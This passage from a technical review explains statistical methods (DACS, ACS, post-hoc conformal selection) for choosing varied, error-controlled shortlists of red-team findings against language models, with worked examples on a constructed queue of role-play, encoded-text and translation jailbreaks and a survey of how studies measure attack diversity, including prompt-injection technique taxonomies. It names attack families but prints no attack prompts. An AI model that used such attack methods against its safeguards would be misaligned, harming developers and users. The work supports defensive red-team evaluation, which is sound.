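Now suppose that $c$ calibration outputs are still above the cut, along with our null candidate. These $c+1$ items are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to be the next one that the cut passes. There is a 1 in $c+1$ chance that it's the candidate, whose e-value then drops to zero. Otherwise it's a calibration output, and the candidate's e-value rises from $(n+1)/(c+1)$ to $(n+1)/c$. On average, the new e-value is

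$$\frac{1}{c+1}\cdot 0 + \frac{c}{c+1}\cdot\frac{n+1}{c} = \frac{n+1}{c+1},$$

which is the same as the old one. In the queue, a null candidate with nine calibration outputs above the cut has an e-value of 10. It has a 10% chance of dropping to zero and a 90% chance of rising to 11.1. Once no calibration outputs are left above the cut, the e-value can only stay where it is or drop to zero.

So the e-value is a supermartingale, like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or unfavourable. The gambler can't expect to profit by choosing when to quit. Likewise, by the optional stopping theorem, the expected e-value at any stopping time is at most its starting value of 1.

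The argument has a gap because whether the candidate is a null is random. Nair and colleagues close it by imagining that the candidate, like the calibration outputs, is scored using its true label. If it is harmful, it goes to the bottom of the list with the calibration outputs that people labelled as harmful. With this score, all $n+1$ items are exchangeable and the game is fair. If the candidate is a null, its true score is the same as the one DACS gave it, so nothing changes. This is enough because the definition of an e-value counts only the cases where the candidate is a null. DACS uses only the clipped score because this step relies on it.

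The cut in CS also comes from a stopping time: it moves up until the estimated share of nulls above it is at most $\alpha$. Nair and colleagues credit this view of BH to *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021), which studies BH when researchers have a sample of nulls but don't know their distribution. DACS starts from this cut and may move it further up.

### Three measures of variety

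To decide when to stop, DACS uses a measure $\varphi$ of how varied a set is. The FDR bound holds for any choice of $\varphi$, and Nair and colleagues use three.

The *underrepresentation index* is for items that fall into $C$ categories, such as attack families. It is the share of the set that belongs to the least-represented category:

$$\varphi(\mathcal{S}) = \min_{c} \frac{N_c(\mathcal{S})}{|\mathcal{S}|},$$

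where $N_c(\mathcal{S})$ is the number of items in category $c$. It ranges from zero, when a category is missing, to $1/C$, when all are equally common. The empty set gets $-1/C$, so any other set beats it.

The other two measures use a matrix $\Sigma$ of similarities between pairs of items. Both are borrowed from finance, where they reward investors for not putting all their money into similar assets. The *Sharpe ratio* divides the size of the set by the square root of its total similarity, and the *Markowitz objective* subtracts a penalty for similarity from the size:

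$$\varphi^{\text{Sharpe}}(\mathcal{S}) = \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in\mathcal{S}}\Sigma_{ij}}}, \qquad \varphi^{\text{Markowitz}}(\mathcal{S}) = |\mathcal{S}| - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i,j\in\mathcal{S}}\Sigma_{ij}.$$

The constant $\gamma > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both measures are zero for the empty set.

We can compare the measures on the queue by giving two candidates a similarity of 0.9 if they belong to the same family and 0 if they don't. Each candidate has a similarity of 1 with itself, and $\gamma$ is 0.2.

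| Selected set (role-play, encoded, translation) | Underrepresentation index | Sharpe ratio | Markowitz objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 5, 2 (the CS set) | 0.07 | 1.37 | −11.9 |
| 18, 5, 2 | 0.08 | 1.40 | −7.0 |
| 6, 2, 2 | 0.20 | 1.57 | 5.9 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 0.20 | 1.73 | 6.7 |

The ten-candidate lists score better than the CS set on all three measures. But the two shorter lists have the same underrepresentation index, because it depends only on the smallest family. A red team that uses this index may get six role-play candidates when it could have had four.

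The Markowitz objective depends a lot on $\gamma$. With the value used here, adding a fifth role-play candidate to the last list would raise its score slightly, and adding a seventh would lower it. The CS set has a negative score, so by this measure it's worse than selecting nothing. In Nair and colleagues' experiments, large values of $\gamma$ tended to favour the empty set, and small ones often made the CS set the best choice. They note that a team can set $\gamma$ after looking at the similarity matrix, as long as the choice depends only on quantities that stay the same when the items are reordered, such as the largest eigenvalue.

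### Choosing when to stop

At each cut, DACS compares the variety it can expect if it stops there with the variety it can expect if it moves on.

The *reward*, $R_t(c)$, is the value of stopping when the cut is at position $t$ and there are $c$ calibration nulls above it. DACS has no information yet about which of the $t$ items are the calibration nulls, so it goes through every possible arrangement. For each one, it finds the most varied set that meets the minimum size. The reward is the average variety of these sets.

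The value of moving on depends on what the next item turns out to be, and on the best decision after that. DACS therefore works backwards from the top of the list. It starts with $E_1(c) = R_1(c)$ and then computes

$$E_t(c) = \max\left\{R_t(c),\;\; \frac{c}{t}\,E_{t-1}(c-1) + \frac{t-c}{t}\,E_{t-1}(c)\right\}.$$

The first term in the brackets is the value of stopping, and the second is the value of moving on. With probability $c/t$ the next item is a calibration null, which lowers the minimum size, and otherwise it's a candidate. The numbers $E_t$ are called the *Snell envelope*. DACS moves the cut up from the CS position and stops as soon as the reward is at least the value of moving on.

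A smaller constructed example has 49 calibration outputs, a pool of 20 and a level of 0.2, so the minimum selection is $2(1+c)$. Seven items remain above the cut. One of them is a calibration null, but its identity is hidden from DACS. The item in third place uses encoded text and the other six use role-play. The measure is the underrepresentation index with two families, so the best possible value is 0.5.

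If DACS stops now, it must select at least four of the six candidates. The encoded-text item is a candidate with probability 6/7, and a list of four that includes it has an index of 1/4. The reward is therefore $6/7 \times 1/4 = 0.214$. If DACS moves on and finds the calibration null, the minimum drops to two. DACS can then pick one candidate from each family and reach 0.5.

| Items above the cut, including one calibration null | Value of stopping | Value of moving on |
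|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.214 | 0.286 |
| 6 | 0.208 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.000 |

DACS moves on from the cut with seven items, and again from the cut with six if it hasn't found the calibration null. It stops with five items left because only four candidates remain, which is the minimum, and losing another would leave nothing to select unless the calibration null turned up later. This plan has a 2 in 7 chance of reaching 0.5.

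This calculation is fast because the value depends only on the position of the cut and the number of calibration nulls above it. Calculations of this kind are often too slow to be practical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

### The approximation behind the stopping rule

The recursion assumes that each item above the cut is equally likely to be one of the remaining calibration nulls, which is generally not quite true. DACS puts calibration outputs that people labelled as harmful at the bottom of the list, but it scores every candidate as if it were a null, so the items above the cut are a mixture of calibration nulls, null candidates and harmful candidates. A good judge will tend to put the harmful candidates first.

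The assumption is nearly right if almost all outputs are null, as they may be in an unfiltered red-team pool. It's less accurate in a pool with many real findings, where the remaining calibration nulls tend to be near the cut. The next item is then more likely to be a calibration null than the recursion assumes, so DACS may stop too early and return a less varied list than it could have.

But an error like this affects only the variety of the list. The stopping rule still uses only what has been revealed, however wrong the assumed probabilities are, so the e-values remain valid and the FDR bound holds. Nair and colleagues prove that DACS gives the highest expected variety of any stopping-time method if the assumption is true, but they don't claim this for the real distribution.

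### Computing the answer for larger pools

For the underrepresentation index, Nair and colleagues can compute everything exactly. The best set at a given cut depends only on how many candidates each family has there, so they average over arrangements with a formula instead of listing them all. The running time grows at worst roughly as the cube of $n+m$ and hardly depends on the number of categories.

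After DACS stops, a simple greedy procedure builds the list. At the middle cut in the queue, it takes both translation tasks and eight more candidates from the other two families. Those eight can be split in any way with at least two from each family, so the procedure might return either of the shorter lists in the table of measures.

The Sharpe ratio and the Markowitz objective have no such formula. In the queue, nine of the 36 items above the CS cut are calibration nulls, which allows about 94 million arrangements. To compute the reward at that cut exactly, DACS would have to find the best set for each arrangement, and this is only one of many rewards. Nair and colleagues use several shortcuts.

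*Monte Carlo sampling* replaces the average over all arrangements with an average over a few hundred random ones. The drug discovery experiment used 500, and the simulations used 300. A *coarse time grid* limits the cuts at which DACS may stop to about 100 or 50. Both shortcuts can make the stopping rule worse and so reduce variety, but it remains a stopping time and the FDR bound doesn't change.

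The *relaxation* does affect the bound. Finding the most varied set of whole candidates is an integer program, and such problems can take impractically long to solve. The relaxed version gives each candidate a weight $\chi_i$ between 0 and 1, subject to

$$\chi_i \le \frac{\alpha e_i}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \chi_j.$$

This is much easier to solve. DACS then selects each candidate at random, with probability equal to its weight. In some of the simulations, at least 90% of the weights were strictly between 0 and 1, so the result can depend heavily on chance.

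The trouble is that the self-consistency condition now holds for the expected size of the list, while its actual size may be smaller. If the weights add up to 10 but the random draw selects only seven candidates, each null makes up 1/7 of the list instead of 1/10. Nair and colleagues prove that the FDR is still at most $1.3\alpha$. To get this number, they take one null candidate and let $x$ be the total weight of all the others. The random draw can multiply the bound on its expected share of the list by at most

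$$\left(1+\frac{1}{x}\right)\left(1-e^{-x}\right),$$

which peaks just below 1.3, when $x$ is about 1.8. For $x = 9$ it is only 1.11, so the extra risk is mostly confined to very short lists.

At a level of 0.2, the proved bound becomes 26%. A team that needs a guaranteed 20% could run the relaxed version at a level of 0.154. Nair and colleagues advise against this adjustment, because the FDR never exceeded the original level in their experiments. A red team with a small shortlist can instead use the relaxation to compute the rewards, and then solve the final problem exactly. The rewards affect only when DACS stops, and the final set is self-consistent in the original sense, so the bound is $\alpha$ again. In the queue, the 24 candidates above the middle cut have about 17 million subsets, few enough for a computer to check every one.

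Nair and colleagues also wrote their own solvers for the relaxed problems. In simulations, these were 13 to more than 100 times as fast as MOSEK, a commercial solver. Starting each problem from the solution to a similar one reduced the running time by up to about another 20%.

### Fixing the level in advance

The red team has to choose $\alpha$ before it looks at the data, and the choice affects variety as well as the number of false alarms. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the minimum selection at the middle cut in the queue would be 7 instead of 10, which would allow a list of three, two and two. DACS never selects anything outside the CS set for the same level, so a team that wants to consider more candidates has to accept a higher FDR.

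A team may only discover afterwards that it chose badly, for instance because the list is longer than its reviewers can read. It can't then rerun DACS at several levels and keep the list it likes best, because the bound is for a single level fixed beforehand. Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, point out that this restriction applies to DACS and to the other extensions of CS that they reviewed. Their own method, post-hoc conformal selection, produces a series of possible sets, each with an estimate $\hat\alpha$ of its FDP. The user can look at them all before choosing one, and the guarantee is

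$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{FDP}}{\hat\alpha}\right] \le 1.$$

The ratio of the true FDP to its estimate $\hat\alpha$ is therefore at most 1 on average, although in a single run the true FDP may be twice the estimate or more. If $\hat\alpha$ is a fixed number, this is the ordinary FDR bound. The user chooses a set by its size and estimated FDP, which could help a red team fit the list to its reviewers' time. However, the method doesn't select for variety.

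## What DACS achieved in tests, and two alternatives

Nair and colleagues compared DACS with CS on hiring records, drug discovery data and simulated data. The calibration set and the pool always came from the same source, through random splits or independent draws, so they were exchangeable by design.

| Data | Calibration set | Pool | Measure of variety | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicants, first setting | 125 | 45 | Underrepresentation index | 1,000 |
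| Job applicants, second setting | 45 | 125 | Underrepresentation index | 1,000 |
| Drug-target pairs | 503 | 215 | Sharpe ratio, Markowitz objective | 250 |
| Simulations, six settings | 500 | 300 | Underrepresentation index | 250 |
| Simulations, four settings | 500 | 100 | Sharpe ratio, Markowitz objective | 250 |

The FDR stayed within the chosen level in all of these tests, including those that used the relaxation, which has a weaker proved bound of $1.3\alpha$.

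### Hiring and drug discovery

The hiring data describe 215 applicants, 69% of whom got the job. A gradient boosting model used every variable except gender to predict who would be hired, and the goal of DACS was to balance the selected set by gender. About two thirds of the applicants were men, and the share of nulls was higher among women (37%) than among men (28%), so balancing the set carelessly could have raised the FDP. The problem with small attack families is similar but more severe.

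DACS selected more balanced sets than CS in both settings and at every level, with the largest gains at high levels. It had lower power because it can only remove applicants from the CS set, and in some cases it removed a substantial share of them. How far it can shrink the set depends on the number of labels. At a level of 0.1, DACS could return as few as 4 of the 45 applicants in the first setting, but no fewer than 28 of the 125 in the second. The average running time was at most 0.08 seconds on a laptop.

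The drug discovery data contain 2,874 pairs of a compound and a target protein, each with a measured binding strength. Nair and colleagues used 2,156 pairs to train a neural network and split the rest into a calibration set and a pool. A pair counted as a real finding if it bound more strongly than the median training pair with the same protein. They set the target FDR level at 0.5 because CS selected very few pairs at stricter levels. But a median threshold makes about half of all pairs null, so even a random selection would have an FDR of around 50%, and the test therefore provides little evidence about FDR control.

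DACS also showed only a marginal gain in variety on the Sharpe ratio. DACS and CS often selected equally varied sets, with nearly the same size and power. Nair and colleagues compared these sets with those DACS could have built at every other cut. The sets from both methods tended to rank low for variety, so other cuts offered more, although choosing a cut in hindsight could break FDR control. On the Markowitz objective, the advantage of DACS grew with the penalty for similarity, which also favours smaller sets.

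These two measures need far more computation than the underrepresentation index. On a single processor core, DACS took just over 25 minutes on average for the Sharpe ratio and up to 2.9 hours for the Markowitz objective. Most of that time is spent on the 500 random arrangements used for each reward, which a team could run in parallel.

### Where DACS did worse than CS

The first six simulations divided the items into two, three or four clusters. Nair and colleagues ran them at levels of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.35, with a neural network, a linear regression and a support vector machine as predictors. When DACS selected anything, its selections were usually spread more evenly across the clusters than those of CS, and in many cases almost exactly evenly. In three of the settings, DACS with the neural network selected at least as many items at a level of 0.35 as CS did at 0.05, so a team that accepts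 a weaker bound can get a more varied list that is no shorter.

However, in some tests DACS returned an empty set more often than CS. This can happen when the cut moves past candidates instead of calibration nulls, which may leave too few candidates to meet the minimum size.

In the setting with four clusters, DACS did worse than CS at the 0.05 level with every predictor, as its average underrepresentation index was lower. With linear regression, it also did worse in two settings at the 0.2 level. Nair and colleagues blame poor predictions for the linear regression results. For the other predictors, they point out that even the largest cluster in the CS set was often small, which left little to prune. When they reduced the pool from 300 to 100, DACS's selections were only slightly more varied than CS's overall, probably for the same reason.

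The other four simulations gave mixed results for the Sharpe ratio. DACS selected more varied sets than CS in some settings, but had no advantage in one of them at high levels. Its sets were about the same size as those from CS in one setting at the 0.05 level, and much smaller in another at 0.35.

### What this suggests for red-team outputs

None of these tests used red-team outputs, and it appears that no published test has yet. The FDR results agree with the theorem where its main assumption holds, but they don't show how fast the FDR would rise if a red team's pool came from a different source than its labels.

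The results on variety are more informative, but somewhat discouraging. DACS gained least when CS selected few items, which is likely when real findings are rare. In the study by Moshood and colleagues, 19 of the flagged cases were real. Even with a perfect judge, CS would select only about 24 of the flagged cases at a level of 0.2, and with a weaker judge it would usually select fewer. In the hiring data, by contrast, most applicants were the equivalent of real findings. A red team with a low share of real findings would therefore probably gain less than the hiring test suggests, unless its pool is large.

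### Re-ranking the candidates along the way

Methods for varied selection existed before DACS, but they control the error rate only in the limit of large samples. *Optimal subsampling via predictive inference* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2024) maximises variety for a fixed number of selections, which would suit a team with a fixed number of review slots. *Real-time selection under general constraints via predictive inference* (Huo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) handles items that arrive one at a time and treats variety as a constraint. Nair and colleagues point out that both methods assume smooth, bounded densities for the predictor's scores, and that even when this assumption holds, the error rate may exceed its target in finite samples. A judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 doesn't meet the assumption.

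Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, offer a method with a finite-sample bound. Adaptive conformal selection (ACS) shares two authors with DACS and also works through a ranked list from the bottom. But DACS keeps the judge's ranking and prunes the CS set, while ACS can change the ranking at every step:

1. Mix the labelled outputs with the pool and hide which items are candidates and which are calibration nulls. ACS may use the labelled harmful outputs freely from the start.
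2. Estimate the share of nulls among the remaining candidates. If the estimate is at most $\alpha$, stop and select all of them.
3. Otherwise, remove the item that ranks lowest. Reveal whether it was a candidate or a labelled output and, if it was labelled, what the label was.
4. Update the ranking with this information, if useful, and return to step 2.

The estimate in step 2 is the same as in CS. With $c$ calibration nulls and $k$ candidates remaining, it is

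$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}} = \frac{m}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1+c}{k},$$

where $n$ leaves out any labelled outputs that the team set aside to train the first ranking model.

The new ranking can depend on the text of every remaining item and on the number of calibration nulls left, but not on which items are the nulls. Gui and colleagues allow a person to adjust the ranking by hand, but someone who had labelled the calibration outputs might recognise them in the list. A red team would therefore need different people to label the outputs and adjust the ranking.

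The proof resembles the one for DACS, but it tracks all the null candidates together. It uses the ratio $a/(1+c)$, where $a$ is the number of null candidates remaining and $c$ is the number of calibration nulls remaining. Removing a harmful item doesn't change the ratio. If the next item removed is a null, it's equally likely to be any of the $a+c$ nulls, because nothing in the ranking distinguishes them. For example, with four null candidates and seven calibration nulls, the ratio is 4/8 = 0.5. When a null is removed, the ratio falls to 3/8 with probability 4/11 or rises to 4/7 with probability 7/11, so its expected value is still 0.5.

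The ratio therefore never rises on average, however cleverly the team re-ranks the items. Its expected value at the start is at most $m/(n+1)$, so the same is true when ACS stops. The true FDP at that point is

$$\frac{a}{k} = \widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}\cdot\frac{n+1}{m}\cdot\frac{a}{1+c}.$$

The estimate is at most $\alpha$ when ACS stops, and the product of the other two factors is at most 1 on average, so the FDR is at most $\alpha$.

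To select for variety, ACS gives each remaining item a score of $(1-\lambda)\hat\delta + \lambda\xi$ and removes the item with the lowest score. $\hat\delta$ is the estimated chance that the item is a real finding, and $\xi$ is higher for items that would make the remaining set less repetitive. ACS finds the $\xi$ values by minimising the average similarity between pairs of items, with more weight on pairs that are likely to be real. Gui and colleagues measure similarity with either a function that decreases with the distance between two items or, for molecules, the Tanimoto coefficient, a standard comparison of chemical structures. They evaluate the result by the average similarity between correctly selected items, so repetition among false alarms doesn't count.

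In simulations with a pool of 200 and a level of 0.1, ACS with $\lambda = 0.3$ selected a more varied set of items than CS and found more of the real ones. Both methods started with the same labels, half for training and half for calibration. ACS could find more because it retrained its model after every ten removals, using the calibration outputs it had revealed.

The gains also appeared in drug discovery data (113 pairs for calibration and 225 in the pool), but they shrank as the task became easier. In the easiest case, only about 20% of the pairs were null and the level was 0.4, so selecting the whole pool would have satisfied the bound. In that case, ACS stops early and has little chance to re-rank anything.

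Gui and colleagues also tested ACS on language-model outputs, using the question-answering and X-ray tasks from *Conformal Alignment*. They aimed for high power and did not measure variety. ACS found a larger number of acceptable outputs than CS, especially with only 100 labelled examples. Power rose further when people labelled each output that ACS removed and ACS added those labels to its training data. This extra labelling makes sense if people have to check the removed outputs anyway, but for a red team it would mean spending reviewers' time on the least promising candidates.

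No experiment compares ACS directly with DACS. Gui and colleagues note that ACS, unlike DACS, isn't limited to subsets of the CS set and can sometimes improve both variety and set size. But ACS must stop as soon as its estimate reaches $\alpha$, and it then selects every remaining candidate, which can include near-copies. DACS can drop near-copies as long as enough candidates remain, so it seems better suited to a red team that wants a short list. ACS seems more useful when labels are scarce and retraining the judge would help.

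### Choosing the error level afterwards

Both methods need a level $\alpha$ fixed in advance, so neither lets a team decide to fill exactly ten review slots. Zhu and Simeone's post-hoc conformal selection allows this. It uses the same e-value as Gauthier and colleagues, a candidate's score divided by an average score. Unlike the e-values in DACS, this e-value doesn't depend on $\alpha$.

The method ranks the candidates by e-value. If $E_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest, the estimated FDP of the top $k$ candidates is

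$$\hat\alpha_k = \frac{m}{k\,E_{(k)}}.$$

Suppose that in a pool of 50 findings, the tenth-highest e-value is 20 and the twentieth-highest is 16. The estimated FDP is then 50/(10 × 20) = 25% for the top ten and about 16% for the top 20. A team with ten slots could take the top ten and accept the 25% estimate, while a team that needs *at least* ten could take the top 20 and get a lower one.

The guarantee, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FDP}/\hat\alpha] \le 1$, holds even though the team chooses after seeing the whole series. The top $k$ candidates are self-consistent at the level $\hat\alpha_k$, so by the earlier proof for self-consistent sets, $\mathrm{FDP}/\hat\alpha_k$ is at most the sum of the nulls' e-values, divided by $m$. This bound is the same for every $k$, and its expected value is at most 1.

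The guarantee doesn't imply that the FDR is at most the average estimate. Zhu and Simeone present that bound only as an approximation. Suppose half of all runs have an estimate of 10% and no nulls, and the other half have an estimate of 50% and only nulls. The ratio is 0 in the first half and 2 in the second, so it averages 1, as required. But the FDR is 50%, while the average estimate is 30%.

Another problem is that when the formula gives an estimate above 1, Zhu and Simeone report it as 1, which can make the guarantee fail. If the pool is a single null and the team always selects it, the ratio is the e-value or 1, whichever is larger. Since the e-value averages 1, the ratio averages more than 1 unless the e-value never varies. A team can avoid this if it is willing to leave its slots empty whenever the estimate reaches 1.

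Zhu and Simeone tested the method on two real datasets, one of sensor readings and one of molecules, and required it to select at least 10% of the pool. It did so in every run, while CS at a comparable level often selected too few molecules. The average FDP for the molecules was higher than with CS, as expected when a method has to fill the list. They also tried the shortcut of running BH at many levels and reporting the level of the set they preferred. The average FDP was then higher than the reported level.

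The e-values depend on the size of the judge's scores, not just their order. For the real datasets, Zhu and Simeone converted each predicted probability to odds and raised the odds to the 50th power. At that power, a few high-scoring calibration nulls can dominate the average and make every candidate's e-value small. A red team would have to choose the power before looking at its calibration labels.

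Zhu and Simeone consider only the top $k$ candidates, but the proof also works for a list chosen for variety. The estimate is $m$ divided by the product of the list's length and its smallest e-value. In the pool of 50, a varied list of ten whose smallest e-value is 20 still has an estimate of 25%. If the team swaps one candidate for a rare translation attack with an e-value of 8, the estimate rises to 62.5%. The team can see how much each addition would raise the estimate before deciding, but one weak candidate can make the estimate for the whole list useless.

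### Bounding the false alarms in a single batch

All the guarantees so far apply to averages, so a single batch can still be very bad. In the earlier example of a perfect judge with too few labels, CS satisfied a 10% bound even though every non-empty list was at least 60% null. By Markov's inequality, an FDR of 10% means only that the FDP reaches 50% in at most one run out of five.

Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, bound the FDP of the actual selected set instead. For a chosen failure probability $\delta$, they compute a limit $\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(t)$ for every p-value threshold $t$, such that

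$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{FDP}(t) \le \widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(t) \text{ for all } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, all the limits hold at once with at least 90% probability, so the team can look at the whole curve before it picks a threshold.

The method relies on exchangeable scores having a random order, whichever judge produced them. Song and colleagues simulate this order by drawing $n+m$ random numbers, treating $n$ of them as calibration scores and computing p-values for the rest. They repeat this many times to draw a curve that shows the most p-values the nulls are likely to produce below each threshold. Comparing this limit with the number of candidates selected gives a bound on the FDP. In a test on drug-target data, the bounds consistently stayed above the true FDP.

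A case from the constructed queue shows how much more demanding this is than an average. Twelve of its 50 candidates rank above all the calibration nulls, and the expected number of nulls among them is at most about 0.5. For three or more of them to be null, three candidates would have to come first in a random ordering of 99 calibration outputs and 50 candidates. The chance of that is 50/149 × 49/148 × 48/147, or 3.6%, so there is at least a 96% chance that the twelve include no more than two nulls. A bound that holds for all thresholds at once has to be somewhat looser. Zhu and Simeone tried bounds of this kind for their own task and found them reliable but overly conservative.

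A limit on the number of nulls is useful to a team that wants variety because it still holds after pruning, which can't add nulls. If the team keeps ten of the twelve, two nulls would be 20% of the list. At this cut, DACS would allow a list as short as three, because an average of 0.5 nulls is 17% of three. But if the batch contains two nulls and both stay on the list, two of the three findings would be false alarms.

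## Deciding what counts as variety among harmful outputs

DACS lets a red team choose the description $Z$ and the measure of variety $\varphi$, and a poor choice can fill the list with findings that all have the same cause.

### Three descriptions of one batch

A red team could describe each candidate by its *harm category* (what the output helps with), its *attack family* (how the prompt obtained the output), or its *text embedding* (a list of numbers that a model computes from the text). Two texts count as similar if the cosine of the angle between their embeddings is close to 1.

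The similarity between two attack prompts' embeddings depends much more on the harmful request than on the attack strategy. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attack prompts for 50 harmful requests. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, prompts that shared both the request and the strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing only the strategy lowered it to 0.65, while changing only the request lowered it to 0.35. Across all combinations of two embedding models and two strategy lists, the request mattered at least twice as much as the strategy.

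The constructed batch below has seven candidates above the cut, numbered from the highest judge score down. The team selects four and breaks ties in favor of the higher score. For the embeddings, we use a similarity of 0.65 for pairs in the same harm category, 0.35 for pairs in the same attack family and an assumed 0.25 for pairs that share neither. With these values, we pick the set of four with the highest Sharpe ratio.

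| Candidate | Harm category | Attack family | Chosen by harm category | Chosen by attack family | Chosen by embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud | Role-play | Yes | Yes | |
| 2 | Privacy | Role-play | Yes | | Yes |
| 3 | Hate | Role-play | Yes | | Yes |
| 4 | Defamation | Role-play | Yes | | Yes |
| 5 | Fraud | Encoded text | | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Fraud | Translation | | Yes | |
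| 7 | Fraud | Fiction | | Yes | |

Choosing by harm category gives four role-play prompts. If they all use one template, the reviewers see the same weakness four times. Choosing by attack family gives four different methods but doesn't show whether any of them works for something other than fraud. The embedding list has three role-play prompts among its four candidates, and its Sharpe ratio is 1.45, compared with 1.40 for the harm-category list and 1.16 for the attack-family list.

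Rewording makes the problem worse. Suppose an attacker rewrites candidate 1 ten times. The versions would have a similarity of about 0.72 to each other, based on the averages in *CoFiBreak*. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, counts two prompts as near-duplicates only above 0.95, and points out that paraphrases of a single template can fall below that cutoff. *JPRO* (2025), a study of attacks on models that also read images, uses a lower cutoff and counts an attack as unique if its similarity to the others is below 0.6. With the text embeddings in *CoFiBreak*, that cutoff would merge the ten rewordings, but it would usually also merge a role-play version and an encoded version of the same request.

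Attack family therefore seems the best of the three for finding separate weaknesses to fix. Harm category is more useful for a team that wants to know which of its policies the model breaks.

### How red-teaming studies measure variety

The simplest measures compare wording. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses 1 − Self-BLEU as its main measure, where Self-BLEU is high if the prompts share many short sequences of words. Replacing words with synonyms is enough to improve this score. *RedTopic* (2025) notes that an earlier method, CALM, explicitly optimised for variety in words and sentences but still produced prompts on a narrow range of topics.

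Tava measures distance between embeddings, but only among attacks that make the same request, which removes most of the effect of topic. If $d_b$ is the average cosine distance (one minus the similarity) between attacks for request $b$, the *attack diversity retention* is

$$\mathrm{ADR} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained attacker})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained attacker})}.$$

After training that rewarded only success, three attackers had an ADR of 0.61 to 0.63, a loss of almost 40% of their original spread. The share of near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%, so most attacks still counted as distinct under the 0.95 cutoff.

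Attackers with similar ADRs can also use very different methods. At the last checkpoint, the first and third attackers had ADRs of 0.64 and 0.62. But 79% of the first attacker's successes in training came from one family, hypothetical framing, while the third attacker's were spread over four families with shares of 32%, 30%, 19% and 17%.

Counting labels gets closer to what a red team wants to know. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to assign each of about 250 attacks to one of 35 tactics. It reports the entropy $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $k$, and the effective number of tactics, $2^H$. The effective number was 4.6 for an attacker trained together with its target and 1.9 for an attacker trained alone.

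Other studies count the categories with at least one success. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six threat categories, and a large batch could easily include a success in every one. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, cross 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles and report the share of the 154 cells that contain an attack. They chose this grid because two attacks with distant embeddings aren't necessarily different attacks.

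Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, compare several of these measures on the same data. They study prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads, and label them with a taxonomy of 34 techniques. Their own attacker succeeded with 31 techniques. A competing attacker, CtH, broke about twice as many test scenarios but used only 21 techniques, and over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. Because coverage grows with the number of successes, they also compared random samples of 98 successes from each attacker, which narrowed the gap to 22.9 techniques against 16.5.

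They also report the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of items. It equals 1 if all the items are identical. One useful test case was a set of 98 successes that all came from a single template and differed only in the attacker's goal. After Damianakis and Psounis masked the goals, the set had a Vendi score of 1.0. Its technique count was still five, because a single text can combine several techniques.

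The choice of embedding model can change how attackers rank on average distance. With one model, *AutoPI* scored slightly higher than PIMiner, 0.47 against 0.45. With another, PIMiner came first with 0.53. Technique labels can also be wrong. When the researchers checked a single labelling call to Claude Opus 5.5 against a reference set, 89% of its detailed labels were correct, and it found 87% of the labels it should have given. They therefore required at least two of three calls to agree.

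### Using the DACS objectives

The underrepresentation index works well for the two genders in the hiring data, but poorly when there are many attack families, because a single missing family makes it zero. With 34 techniques and one label per candidate, any selection of fewer than 34 candidates scores zero, whether it covers 30 techniques or one.

The index also affects when DACS stops. Suppose the constructed queue has a fourth family with no items above the CS cut. Every non-empty list then scores zero at this cut and all higher cuts. Moving to a higher cut can't improve the score, so DACS stops immediately and must keep at least 25 of the 27 candidates. Since all such lists score the same, the index doesn't help DACS choose among them. A red team can avoid this by leaving out families that have no items above the CS cut, as long as it counts calibration outputs and candidates together.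 DACS already has the ranked descriptions at that point, so the stopping rule remains valid.

The index doesn't account for the size of the list either. A list with one candidate from each of three families scores 1/3, and so does a list with ten from each. The longer list could be much more or much less useful, depending on whether the team has time to read it.

The Sharpe ratio and the Markowitz objective do account for size, but they reward outliers. Adding candidate $j$ to a set $\mathcal{S}$ changes the Markowitz objective by

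$$1 - \frac{\gamma}{2} - \gamma\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}} \Sigma_{ij}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, a candidate that resembles nothing in the set adds 0.9, while a fifth role-play candidate in the queue adds only 0.18. The outlier may be a new kind of attack, but also may just be garbled text or a mistake by the judge.

Length can also make a text look unusual. In Tava's data from the untrained attackers, the average distance was 0.24 to 0.26 among the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 among the longest third. An objective based on these distances would tend to favour short prompts.

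A team that wants to use embeddings should at least remove the topic first. Song, Liu and colleagues fit a transformation that prevents any linear model from recovering the request from the embedding. Damianakis and Psounis replace goals, names and account numbers with placeholders before computing the embeddings. Neither method removes differences in length or style.

### A coverage count

A more direct objective is to count the attack families on the list. The count alone would not work, because adding a candidate never lowers it, so the full CS set would always be among the best choices. The objective needs a small cost for each candidate:

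$$\varphi(\mathcal{S}) = F(\mathcal{S}) - \lambda|\mathcal{S}|,$$

where $F(\mathcal{S})$ is the number of families with at least one candidate in $\mathcal{S}$, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a new family is worth ten extra candidates to read. This is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it with DACS.

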